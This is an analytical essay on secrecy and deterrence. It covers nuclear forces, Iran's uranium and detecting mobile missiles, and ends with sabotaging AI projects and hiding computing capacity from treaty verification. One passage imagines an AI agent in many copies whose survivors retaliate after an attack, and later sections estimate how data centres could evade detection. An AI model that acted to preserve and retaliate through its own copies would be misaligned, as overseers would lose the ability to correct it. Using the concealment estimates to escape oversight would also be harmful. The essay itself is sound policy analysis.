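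Holmes adds that strict secrecy can make the weapon less effective. Crews that never practise under realistic conditions may use it badly, and it may not work at all. Secrecy can also keep a government's own leaders from understanding its weapons. Green and Long describe classified war games in which most players knew nothing about certain secret weapons and had to take their effects on trust. One participant called them "magic pixie dust". Leaders who don't understand a hidden force are unlikely to make good threats with it.

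### Building against the worst case

A rival that knows a force exists but doesn't know its size has reason to plan for the worst, and it may buy weapons to match its highest estimate.

The best-known case is the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and in 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a promise to close the gap. But satellites began returning photographs that August, and by September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

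The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Khrushchev's bluff had failed, and the American build-up continued. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

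The missile gap cannot explain the whole build-up, because most of it came after satellites had disproved the gap. Congress and the armed services wanted more missiles for reasons of their own. McNamara's explanation still makes sense, because satellites can show today's launchers but not what a government intends to build in the next five years. Khrushchev had also boasted about his missiles while hiding how many he had, and secrecy without the boasts might have produced a lower estimate.

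China boasted much less, and American estimates of its arsenal were still too high. In 1984, according to Kristensen and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. A 1999 study by the same agency projected more than 460 by 2020. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads in its tunnels. That was nearly five times as many as China could have made from the bomb material Wu counted two years later. Critics also found that some of Karber's evidence came from unreliable internet posts.

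According to Kristensen and colleagues, such errors last because governments rarely publish the evidence behind their estimates, which could expose their sources. Outside experts and officials then cite one another until a guess looks well established. Even the Pentagon's former projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035 appears to be a simple extension of the growth of 2019–2023. Chinese officials have called the American claims exaggerated but have not published a number that would correct them.

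A secretive state cannot rely on its rivals to overestimate its forces. The Pentagon's estimate of China's nuclear warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, faster growth than the 1999 study projected, and the 2020 estimate may have been too low.

As Wu argues, overestimates can also make rivals more cautious. Whether that caution compensates for the weapons a rival buys depends on how many it buys. Suppose a state hides 20 missiles among 200 possible sites, and its rival buys two warheads for each missile it believes exists. Each warhead has an 85 per cent chance of destroying the site it hits.

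| | Rival knows there are 20 missiles | Rival believes there are 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads the rival buys | 40 | 200 |
| Survivors the rival expects | about 17 | 15 |
| Survivors there would really be | about 17 | 3 |

In this example the hider gains nothing from the overestimate. The rival expects slightly fewer survivors than it would if it knew the truth, because it has bought enough warheads to attack every site. If the rival later learns that there are only 20 missiles, it will no longer be cautious and will still have its 200 warheads. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position after 1961, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to make up for it.

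Wu's argument works better if the rival does not respond by arming. A rival that had only 40 warheads and believed there were 100 missiles would expect 83 to survive. The American response to China during the Cold War may have been closer to this case, since the United States was building mainly against the Soviet Union and had little reason to buy many extra warheads for China.

### Bargains that secrecy can prevent

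War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement is usually better for both than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find it. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The challenger thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. It expects war to be worth 60, so it will not settle for less. The defender has hidden forces and knows that the challenger's real chance is 40 per cent. The defender expects war to be worth 50 to itself, so it will concede at most 50, and they fight. If the challenger had known about the hidden forces, it would have accepted anything above 30.

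The defender can say that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak defender would say the same, and proof might help the challenger prepare. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japanese commanders had reason to think their own chances were much better than the Russians believed. Telling the Russians why would have weakened the plans those chances depended on.

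Private information causes this trouble mainly when the hidden side is stronger than its rival thinks. If the challenger in the example believed its chance was only 20 per cent, it would settle for anything above 10 per cent, and the defender would get a better bargain than if the challenger had known the truth. Secrecy can therefore help a weak state in bargaining but lead a strong one into a war it could have avoided.

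Secrecy makes disarmament agreements harder to reach, because each side wants proof that the other is keeping to the limits. A state could let inspectors in to show that it was complying, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it may refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy attack it. They therefore argue that fear of cheating only partly explains the lack of such agreements.

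Their model has one state that might arm secretly and a rival that monitors it. Leaving out a discount for delay, the first state will keep an agreement if

$$\left[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)\right]S\ge\lambda T-k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the most the rival can offer in return for compliance, $T$ is what the first state would gain from having the new weapons rather than being caught, and $k$ is the cost of the programme. If $\lambda$ is 10 per cent, $S$ is 20, $T$ is 100 and $k$ is 1, the rival needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting a programme.

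Suppose spies and satellites give the rival only a 20 per cent chance of detection, so the first state has to admit inspectors. The more the inspectors see, the more tempting an attack becomes. In a simplified version of the model, let the agreement be worth 30 to the rival and an attack be worth 10 if monitoring reveals nothing useful. If every ten percentage points of detection add 4 to the value of an attack, the rival will keep the agreement as long as the chance of detection, $\tau$, is no more than 50 per cent, and inspections that bring $\tau$ to between 39 and 50 per cent will satisfy both states. If every ten points add 6, the rival will prefer to attack once $\tau$ passes 33 per cent, which is below the 39 per cent minimum, so no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

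A state is likely to face the second situation if its few missiles survive only because nobody knows where they are. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worst in closed countries, where a weapons inspector might also learn about the condition of the army or disloyalty among officials, and for activities that could take place at many military bases.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on armies without inspections. Limits on battleships succeeded because governments could check them by espionage. During the Cold War, most Soviet-American agreements covered weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory. After 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspectors because it feared that the United States would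 use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Their cases show that governments often worried about the trade-off, but the percentage does not measure how much arming it caused.

Choosing carefully what to limit can reduce the problem. The plants that make bomb material are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without visiting missile bases. A limit of a hundred weapons also needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few extra weapons matter less to a rival that already faces a hundred. START I's rules for mobile missiles eased the problem by revealing how many missiles there were but not where they would be in wartime. This approach would not help a state that wants to hide both.

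In the model, the difficulty arises both because one side keeps secrets and because its rival cannot make a believable promise not to use what it learns. Iran gave a similar reason for keeping inspectors out in early 2026.

### Iran's uranium after June 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Enrichment to 60 per cent is a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer. If enriched further, the uranium would be enough for up to ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

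The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025. They later returned to the unbombed sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. On 27 February 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) said the agency could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors normally check such material every month, but they had not seen it for more than eight months. The agency also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, or exactly where its newest enrichment plant was. Satellite photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium.

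Foreign governments were less uncertain than this suggests. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the agency and Western powers believed most of the 60 per cent uranium had survived. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* described it as probably intact but out of reach because of the bombing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Witkoff says Iran boasted it had enough enriched fuel*, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said Iranian negotiators had told him they controlled 460 kilograms. The main doubts were about where the uranium was and how soon Iran could use it.

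In a letter of 2 February, Iran told the agency that while threats against it continued, normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". Inspectors who confirmed which tunnels still held uranium might also have shown Israel and the United States what to bomb next. The agency replied that Iran's legal duty to admit them did not depend on the threats ending.

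The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In a statement that CTV News printed in full, President Trump said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild" its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. He did not mention missing uranium. Neither did the American ambassador's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2026), which argued that Iran was building missiles to shield the revival of its nuclear programme. Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and ensuring that it never had a nuclear weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

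On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. His intelligence officials did not support this. Time (2026) quoted written testimony from Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June. At the hearing, according to Al-Monitor (2026), she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* reported that Grossi had seen no sign of a "structured nuclear weapons program".

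On the public record, doubt about the surviving uranium was not a main stated reason for starting the second war. American leaders claimed to know what Iran was doing. The lack of inspections may still have helped them, since no inspector could visit the bombed sites and disprove the two-week claim. But less secrecy might not have prevented the attack. At talks on 26 February, Iran offered broad inspections and a multi-year pause in enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). Its foreign minister later said it had also offered to dilute the 60 per cent uranium. The Association, which called the attack illegal, thinks Trump had probably decided on war by the time those talks ended.

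In Ynet's *Netanyahu: war will be quick*, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gives as a reason for the war that Iran was digging new bunkers that would have made its missile and nuclear programmes "immune within months". A state that starts to hide or shelter its forces may be in most danger before it finishes, because a rival that sees the digging knows that an attack will be harder later.

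The surviving uranium became a stated reason to continue the war. In May, *Netanyahu says war with Iran isn't over, need to secure uranium* (Roy, 2026) quoted Netanyahu as saying the war was "not over" because the material was still in Iran and someone had to go in and remove it. By then the fighting had made the uncertainty worse. In its 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA again could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since the February attack. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026), which covered the six months after the attack, reported that fighting had resumed after a conditional ceasefire and that the two governments were not holding talks to end it.

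These events are a poor test of whether doubt deters, because Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Let $u$ be the chance that its hidden uranium has survived and that Iran can still use it. Suppose that leaving Iran alone would do the attacker an expected harm of $100u$, that another attack would halve this harm, and that Iran's conventional missiles would do harm of 10 in reply. The attacker gains $50u$ and loses 10, so it strikes if $u$ is above 20 per cent, and the case for attacking grows stronger as $u$ rises.

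Now suppose that the hidden stock consists of finished nuclear weapons. If any survived, there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner would fire them, and the attacker would then lose 1,000. Attacking still gains $50u$, but the expected loss is now $10+300u$, which is always larger. The doubt that encouraged an attack when the stock was uranium therefore discourages one when it is weapons.

Iran's experience is therefore mainly a warning to governments that hide the makings of a bomb. A state that already has nuclear weapons could face the same danger if its rival thought those weapons would not be ready in time, perhaps because the warheads were stored far from the missiles.

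## How better detection wears concealment down

A hidden force can lose its protection much faster than a large visible one, and its owner may not notice. If a rival's warheads become more accurate, a state with 200 silos can learn this from the rival's tests, estimate how many silos would still survive an attack, and build more. Twenty hidden missiles can lose their protection on the day the rival works out where they are. The rival will keep the discovery secret, so the state may rely on the same hiding places for years.

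### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

The best-known evidence that mobile missiles are hard to find comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired at least 88 Scuds at Israel and the Gulf states. Coalition planners expected Iraq to attack Israel from fixed launchers in its western desert, and their aircraft bombed these in the first hours of the war. But Iraq fired only from mobile launchers, which it had already hidden. *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts* (Kipphut, 2003) reports that aircrews and special forces claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, but that no technical evidence shows they destroyed any.

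The coalition's total of 1,460 strikes against Scud targets overstates how thorough the hunt was. By Kipphut's count, only 15 per cent, or about 220 strikes, were aimed at launchers in the open. Half hit fixed sites or structures that might hide a launcher, such as overpasses, and 30 per cent hit factories and other infrastructure.

Iraqi crews were also better at hiding than the planners expected. According to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001), Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and fire a missile, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. They put out decoys, some from East Germany, and avoided transmissions that would give them away. UN inspectors later found that they could not tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards. Rosenau reports that patrolling aircrews saw launches on 42 occasions but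 could locate the target well enough to release weapons on only eight of them.

The patrols had some effect. Iraq went from five launches a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day after that, according to Pentagon figures cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Kipphut notes that the rate rose again in the last week. Slowing the enemy's fire is useful in a conventional war, but a nuclear first strike has to destroy the missiles before launch.

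As Wu warned, the hunt for Iraq's Scuds is a poor guide to a search for Chinese missiles, which American intelligence watches much more closely. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, give several reasons for this. Before the war, nobody had mapped the Scud crews' hiding places and launch sites. Iraq sent its orders by landline and courier, which left few signals to intercept. A nuclear force that did the same would be slow to retaliate and might lose contact with its leaders in an attack. A Scud weighs less than half as much as a large mobile missile such as the Soviet SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide. The coalition also took few risks to stop an inaccurate conventional weapon, and it was not using nuclear warheads, which can destroy a launcher without a direct hit.

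### From a sighting to a strike

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker must detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, and strike before it gets away. If each step works nine times in ten, the attack succeeds about 66 per cent of the time. In 1991 aircrews could often see a launch from far away, especially at night, but could not pick out the launcher from other vehicles on the ground.

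Identification is hard partly because launchers are rare. Suppose 20 launchers are moving among 50,000 lorries, and an image-recognition system mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. It will flag 500 lorries along with the real launchers. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, it will flag only five lorries. Better software could therefore make launchers much easier to identify, even with the same cameras and radars.

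Tracking is a race against time. If a launcher can travel at speed $v$ in any direction, then after time $t$ it may be anywhere in an area of

$$A=\pi v^2t^2.$$

The Pentagon calculated that a Scud launcher could be five miles from its launch site in ten minutes, leaving 78 square miles to search. If the launcher drives for twice as long at the same speed, the search area quadruples.

The important interval is between the last sighting of a launcher and the arrival of a weapon. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis that found the US Air Force could, with better procedures, aim ten Minuteman missiles at new targets in just under 12 minutes. An intercontinental missile then takes about half an hour to arrive. The table assumes a launcher that moves at 30 miles an hour and a warhead that destroys any launcher within two miles.

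| Attack | Time the launcher has to move | Area it could be in (square miles) | Warheads needed in open country | Warheads needed if it stays on one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby weapon, fresh sighting | 10 minutes | 79 | 7 | 3 |
| Intercontinental missile, fresh sighting | 42 minutes | 1,385 | 111 | 11 |
| Intercontinental missile, sighting 30 minutes old | 72 minutes | 4,072 | 324 | 18 |
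| Intercontinental missile, sighting an hour old | 102 minutes | 8,171 | 651 | 26 |

The figures for open country are minimums, because circular blast areas leave gaps unless they overlap. Knowing that the launcher must stay on one road helps the attacker more than an extra hour of warning would. This advantage is realistic against very heavy vehicles such as the SS-25. It weighs more than 100 tons, and Long and Green point out that it can use only certain roads and would move slowly off them. The table also assumes that the crew drives off at full speed immediately after the sighting. A crew that does not know a satellite has spotted it may stay parked, and one warhead may then be enough.

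More frequent satellite passes also make it harder for convoys to move. Chinese convoys stop and camouflage themselves when a foreign satellite is about to pass over. If each stop takes 20 minutes, a convoy can travel for 70 minutes between stops when satellites pass every 90 minutes, but it can never move when they pass every 20 minutes. A review of Lieber and Press's work published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, stresses this shift from occasional sensing to persistent sensing with real-time data.

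### What years of watching can achieve

Western analysts have underestimated this kind of intelligence before. In the 1950s most strategists at RAND thought the United States could not find the Soviet Union's bomber bases. But according to Long and Green, American intelligence interviewed more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, including prisoners of war and German scientists. Spy planes and satellites later filled the gaps. By 1960 Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this work, was calling the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks", because crews needed six to eight hours just to load them.

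A submarine can sometimes be heard from hundreds of miles away, because sound bends towards the depth at which it travels most slowly and can become trapped there. The US Navy placed microphones on the seabed to exploit this. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring American cities within range, and the microphones showed roughly where they were. A quiet American submarine could then follow one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing.

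In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines whose longer-range missiles let them stay in home waters, which were too shallow for this long-distance listening. The United States responded with ships that towed sensitive microphones nearer to Soviet waters, and it reportedly tapped the Soviet navy's undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling "very comfortable" that his forces could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice. Nobody tested this in war, and Long and Green accept that the longer-range missiles had made the submarines much harder to hunt.

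The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 in 1985, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find and attack such missiles. According to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. Long and Green explain how intercepts could have helped. A crew might report by radio that it had reached "Location XYZ". Once analysts had matched that name to a place on satellite photographs, every later report from there would give them the missile's exact position.

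A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of the SS-24, a missile carried on trains. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's work against mobile missiles, but the government redacted them. Long and Green infer that the effort had at least some success, but take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

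Since 1991 the United States has added stealthy drones, systems that quickly combine intercepts from many sources, and ground sensors small enough to pass as rocks. Long and Green note that Li Bin considered only radar satellites when he analysed whether the United States could track China's mobile missiles. He may be right about satellites, but a drone may still detect a missile that they cannot track.

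### Lieber and Press on accuracy and sensors

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the broadest case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their research, they estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo has risen from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent today. An attack with two such warheads on each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos in 1985 and would leave about two today.

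Large forces in known positions have therefore lost much of their protection too. Lieber and Press are more cautious about hidden forces. They say finding mobile missiles "remains a major challenge", but that better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing are making hiding harder than ever. They also say the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War.

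Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy. A state that has used secrecy to make up for small numbers may have to build more weapons if hiding becomes less reliable, and China may have built its new silos partly for this reason. But they are describing the most advanced military powers, and they expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen. A state whose main rival has few satellites and no stealthy drones may be able to rely on hiding for much longer.

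### Deception and artificial intelligence

The side that hides can also improve its methods. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), by the strategist Paul Bracken, describes mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. When radar made bombers visible, air forces began flying low, jamming the radar and dropping strips of metal to confuse it.

Several analysts expect artificial intelligence to make hidden forces easier to find, because it can combine huge amounts of data from different sensors. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes three of them. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warns that even mobile missiles and submarines may become vulnerable. Bracken thinks AI may finally give commanders the complete view of the battlefield that people have long predicted. James Johnson writes that AI could make hunting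 for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

In the passages Lin quotes, all three predict what AI could do, and none reports how often a system has found a real launcher or submarine. A military that knew its success rate would have good reason to keep it secret, as the United States did when it tracked Soviet submarines. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how much AI has already improved the search.

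In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Lin reviews, Edward Geist argues that AI will not make the battlefield transparent. One of his reasons is that sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so analysts need some way to decide which reports to ignore. Collecting more reports does not solve this, because the new ones may also be false.

His other reason is mathematical. A computer has to work out which of many possible situations fits all the reports it has received. If any of 40 unidentified vehicles might be a launcher, there are about a trillion possible combinations. More data rules some out but also gives the computer more to reconcile, and in the hardest cases the computing needed grows faster than anyone can supply it.

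Lin points out that real battlefields may rarely produce the hardest cases, and that a computer can often find a nearly perfect answer much more quickly than a perfect one. This helps a general fighting a conventional battle more than someone planning a disarming strike, because an answer that locates 18 of 20 missiles leaves two for retaliation. But an attacker looking for 20 heavy vehicles on known roads does not need to understand the whole battlefield, so the mathematical limit may matter little against a small force.

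Geist's point about false data is stronger, because the defender can create such data on purpose. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear that AI will enable disarming strikes with Geist's idea of a "fog of war machine", which would use AI to deceive the attacker. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, explains that these machines would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. For instance, a state could broadcast radio traffic from nonexistent missile convoys while showing decoys to satellites.

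In Lin's account, the defender has an advantage because it knows its own missiles best. It can run its own detection software on them, see what gives them away and fix it, while the attacker has to guess what has changed. But the defender can test its decoys only against sensors it knows about. Like the dummies in the MX plan, a decoy fails if even one of the attacker's sensors can tell it from a real missile.

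A defender that is unsure whether its hiding places still work may also take dangerous precautions. Long and Green expect a threatened state to disperse its missiles, raise their readiness or let local commanders decide when to fire. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are less confident they can retaliate are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed. So better detection could make nuclear war more likely even if no attacker became confident enough to strike first.

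### Finding nearly everything

An attacker that wants to avoid all retaliation has to destroy every missile, so a large improvement in detection may bring it little benefit. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 missiles survives if the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance that at least one of 20 survives |
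|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 75% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.7% | 6% |

The 75 per cent in the second row was the top of the range the United States set as its minimum goal against Soviet mobile missiles. Reaching it would have greatly reduced the damage from Soviet retaliation, but against a force of 20 missiles the attacker would still almost certainly suffer some. Even at 99 per cent, the remaining risk would be enough to deter an attacker whom a 5 per cent risk would deter, as Healey thought it would the Russians.

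Missile defence makes partial progress in detection more valuable. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles has a 12 per cent chance of escaping unharmed. If it can also shoot down up to two survivors, that chance rises to 68 per cent.

The table is most misleading when one discovery exposes the whole force. An attacker that finds missiles one at a time improves slowly, and the defender has many chances to notice and respond. If the attacker instead breaks the code that every crew uses to report its position, its chance of destroying each missile might jump from 50 to 99 per cent in a day. The chance that at least one missile survives would then fall from near certainty to 18 per cent, while the defender would see no change in how well hidden the missiles seemed.

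## Whether doubt about surviving AI copies or computing capacity could deter

Doubt about what would survive a first strike against artificial intelligence plays a different part depending on the target. A government might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from building a much more powerful AI. The victim would be a state with ordinary weapons, and hiding some of its *computing capacity* (the chips, power and data centres that AI needs) might let its project continue. Alternatively, a government or a rival AI system might attack an AI agent that exists in many copies, and any retaliation would have to come from the surviving copies.

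### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal for the first case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if only one state had *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could dominate every other state. It might even find the submarines and mobile missiles its rivals rely on for nuclear retaliation. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have strong reasons to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

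Under MAIM, whose name echoes mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to strike before its rival finishes a project rather than in retaliation. Each side's data centres therefore have to stay vulnerable, whereas a nuclear power protects its missiles so that it can strike back after an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious actions a state could take against a rival's AI development. It would begin by spying on the rival's AI developers. It might then secretly sabotage the training of a new model, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations. Next, it could fire missiles at the same targets, and then threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. For example, a developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that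 does world-class research at 100 times human speed.

For now, a state would struggle to protect such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centres for months.

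Data centres have already been attacked in war. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages and show that a government at war may strike computing capacity, but not that one would start a war to stop an AI project.

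Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this vulnerability, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. They recommend agreements not to fortify data centres, because even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. They also want data centres far from cities and open enough that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They suggest using AI inspectors, which could examine the code at a site and report only whether it was following the rules. This would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where human inspectors learn things that would help an attacker. Inspecting a data centre is also less risky for its owner than inspecting a hidden missile, because the data centre's location is usually public already.

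### Whether rivals can see enough

A state planning preventive sabotage has to work out what its rival is about to achieve, whereas a state that retaliates knows it has been attacked. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China can reliably work this out about the other. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less computing than its American competitors. Work spread across many laboratories is harder to follow, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it in time.

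Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage it by mistake, or might miss a new design that gives China superintelligence first. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. About 70 per cent of the flagged projects would then be harmless, and the agencies would still miss one real bid in five. A country that is not close to success may also have a reason to attack first, if it fears that its rival thinks it is close.

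Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and doubt that MAIM has them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to attribute. The victim can expect its retaliatory force to survive and get through, nuclear weapons do not escape their owners' control, and both sides understand all this. AI development, by contrast, is gradual, so there may be no obvious moment to act. The owner of a sabotaged data centre can also rebuild it or move the work elsewhere.

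*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that critics are judging a theory of preemption by the standards of retaliation. A state that sabotages a project in advance does not need a force that can survive an attack, and its threat can work even if nobody can prove who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. This answers the complaints about attribution and survival but not the one about visibility, because preemption requires more knowledge of the rival than retaliation does.

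Hendrycks and Khoja think the threshold for sabotage can be imprecise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the limit. But Wildeford and Delaney argue from a similar American statement of 2018 that China may not dare to sabotage an American AI project if it fears that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. The two arguments are hard to combine, because if a vague nuclear threat has protected the American power grid, it may protect American data centres as well, and MAIM would then restrain the United States much less than China.

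This kind of ambiguity is about what a state would do rather than what it has. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome some ambiguity about when a state would act, but they want as little as possible about where computing capacity is and what it is used for.

### How much computing capacity a state could hide

Researchers who study how to enforce AI treaties have produced the most useful estimates. They usually measure capacity in *H100-equivalents*, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can find most data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. A site of that capacity can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that few buildings of that size have. A site with a tenth of the capacity has coolers that look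 like those on a hospital or hotel, and one with a hundredth fits into a 12-metre container.

Their threshold rests on one experiment, in which a computer program looked for data centres in satellite images. It found all those above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to hide its data centres might defeat methods that work on commercial ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that with active concealment nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* says that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres.

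Sales records set a rough limit on how many chips could be missing. The research institute Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million chips in one place would draw roughly a gigawatt of power and be very conspicuous, so any hidden capacity on that scale would probably be spread over many sites.

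A government might be able to power a large hidden data centre without drawing on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce electricity on this scale. Some methods for detecting underground construction could not, by themselves, tell a data centre from other underground structures.

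The seabed looks like a less promising hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water. Cooling would be easy and existing cables could carry the power, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many repairs need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand.

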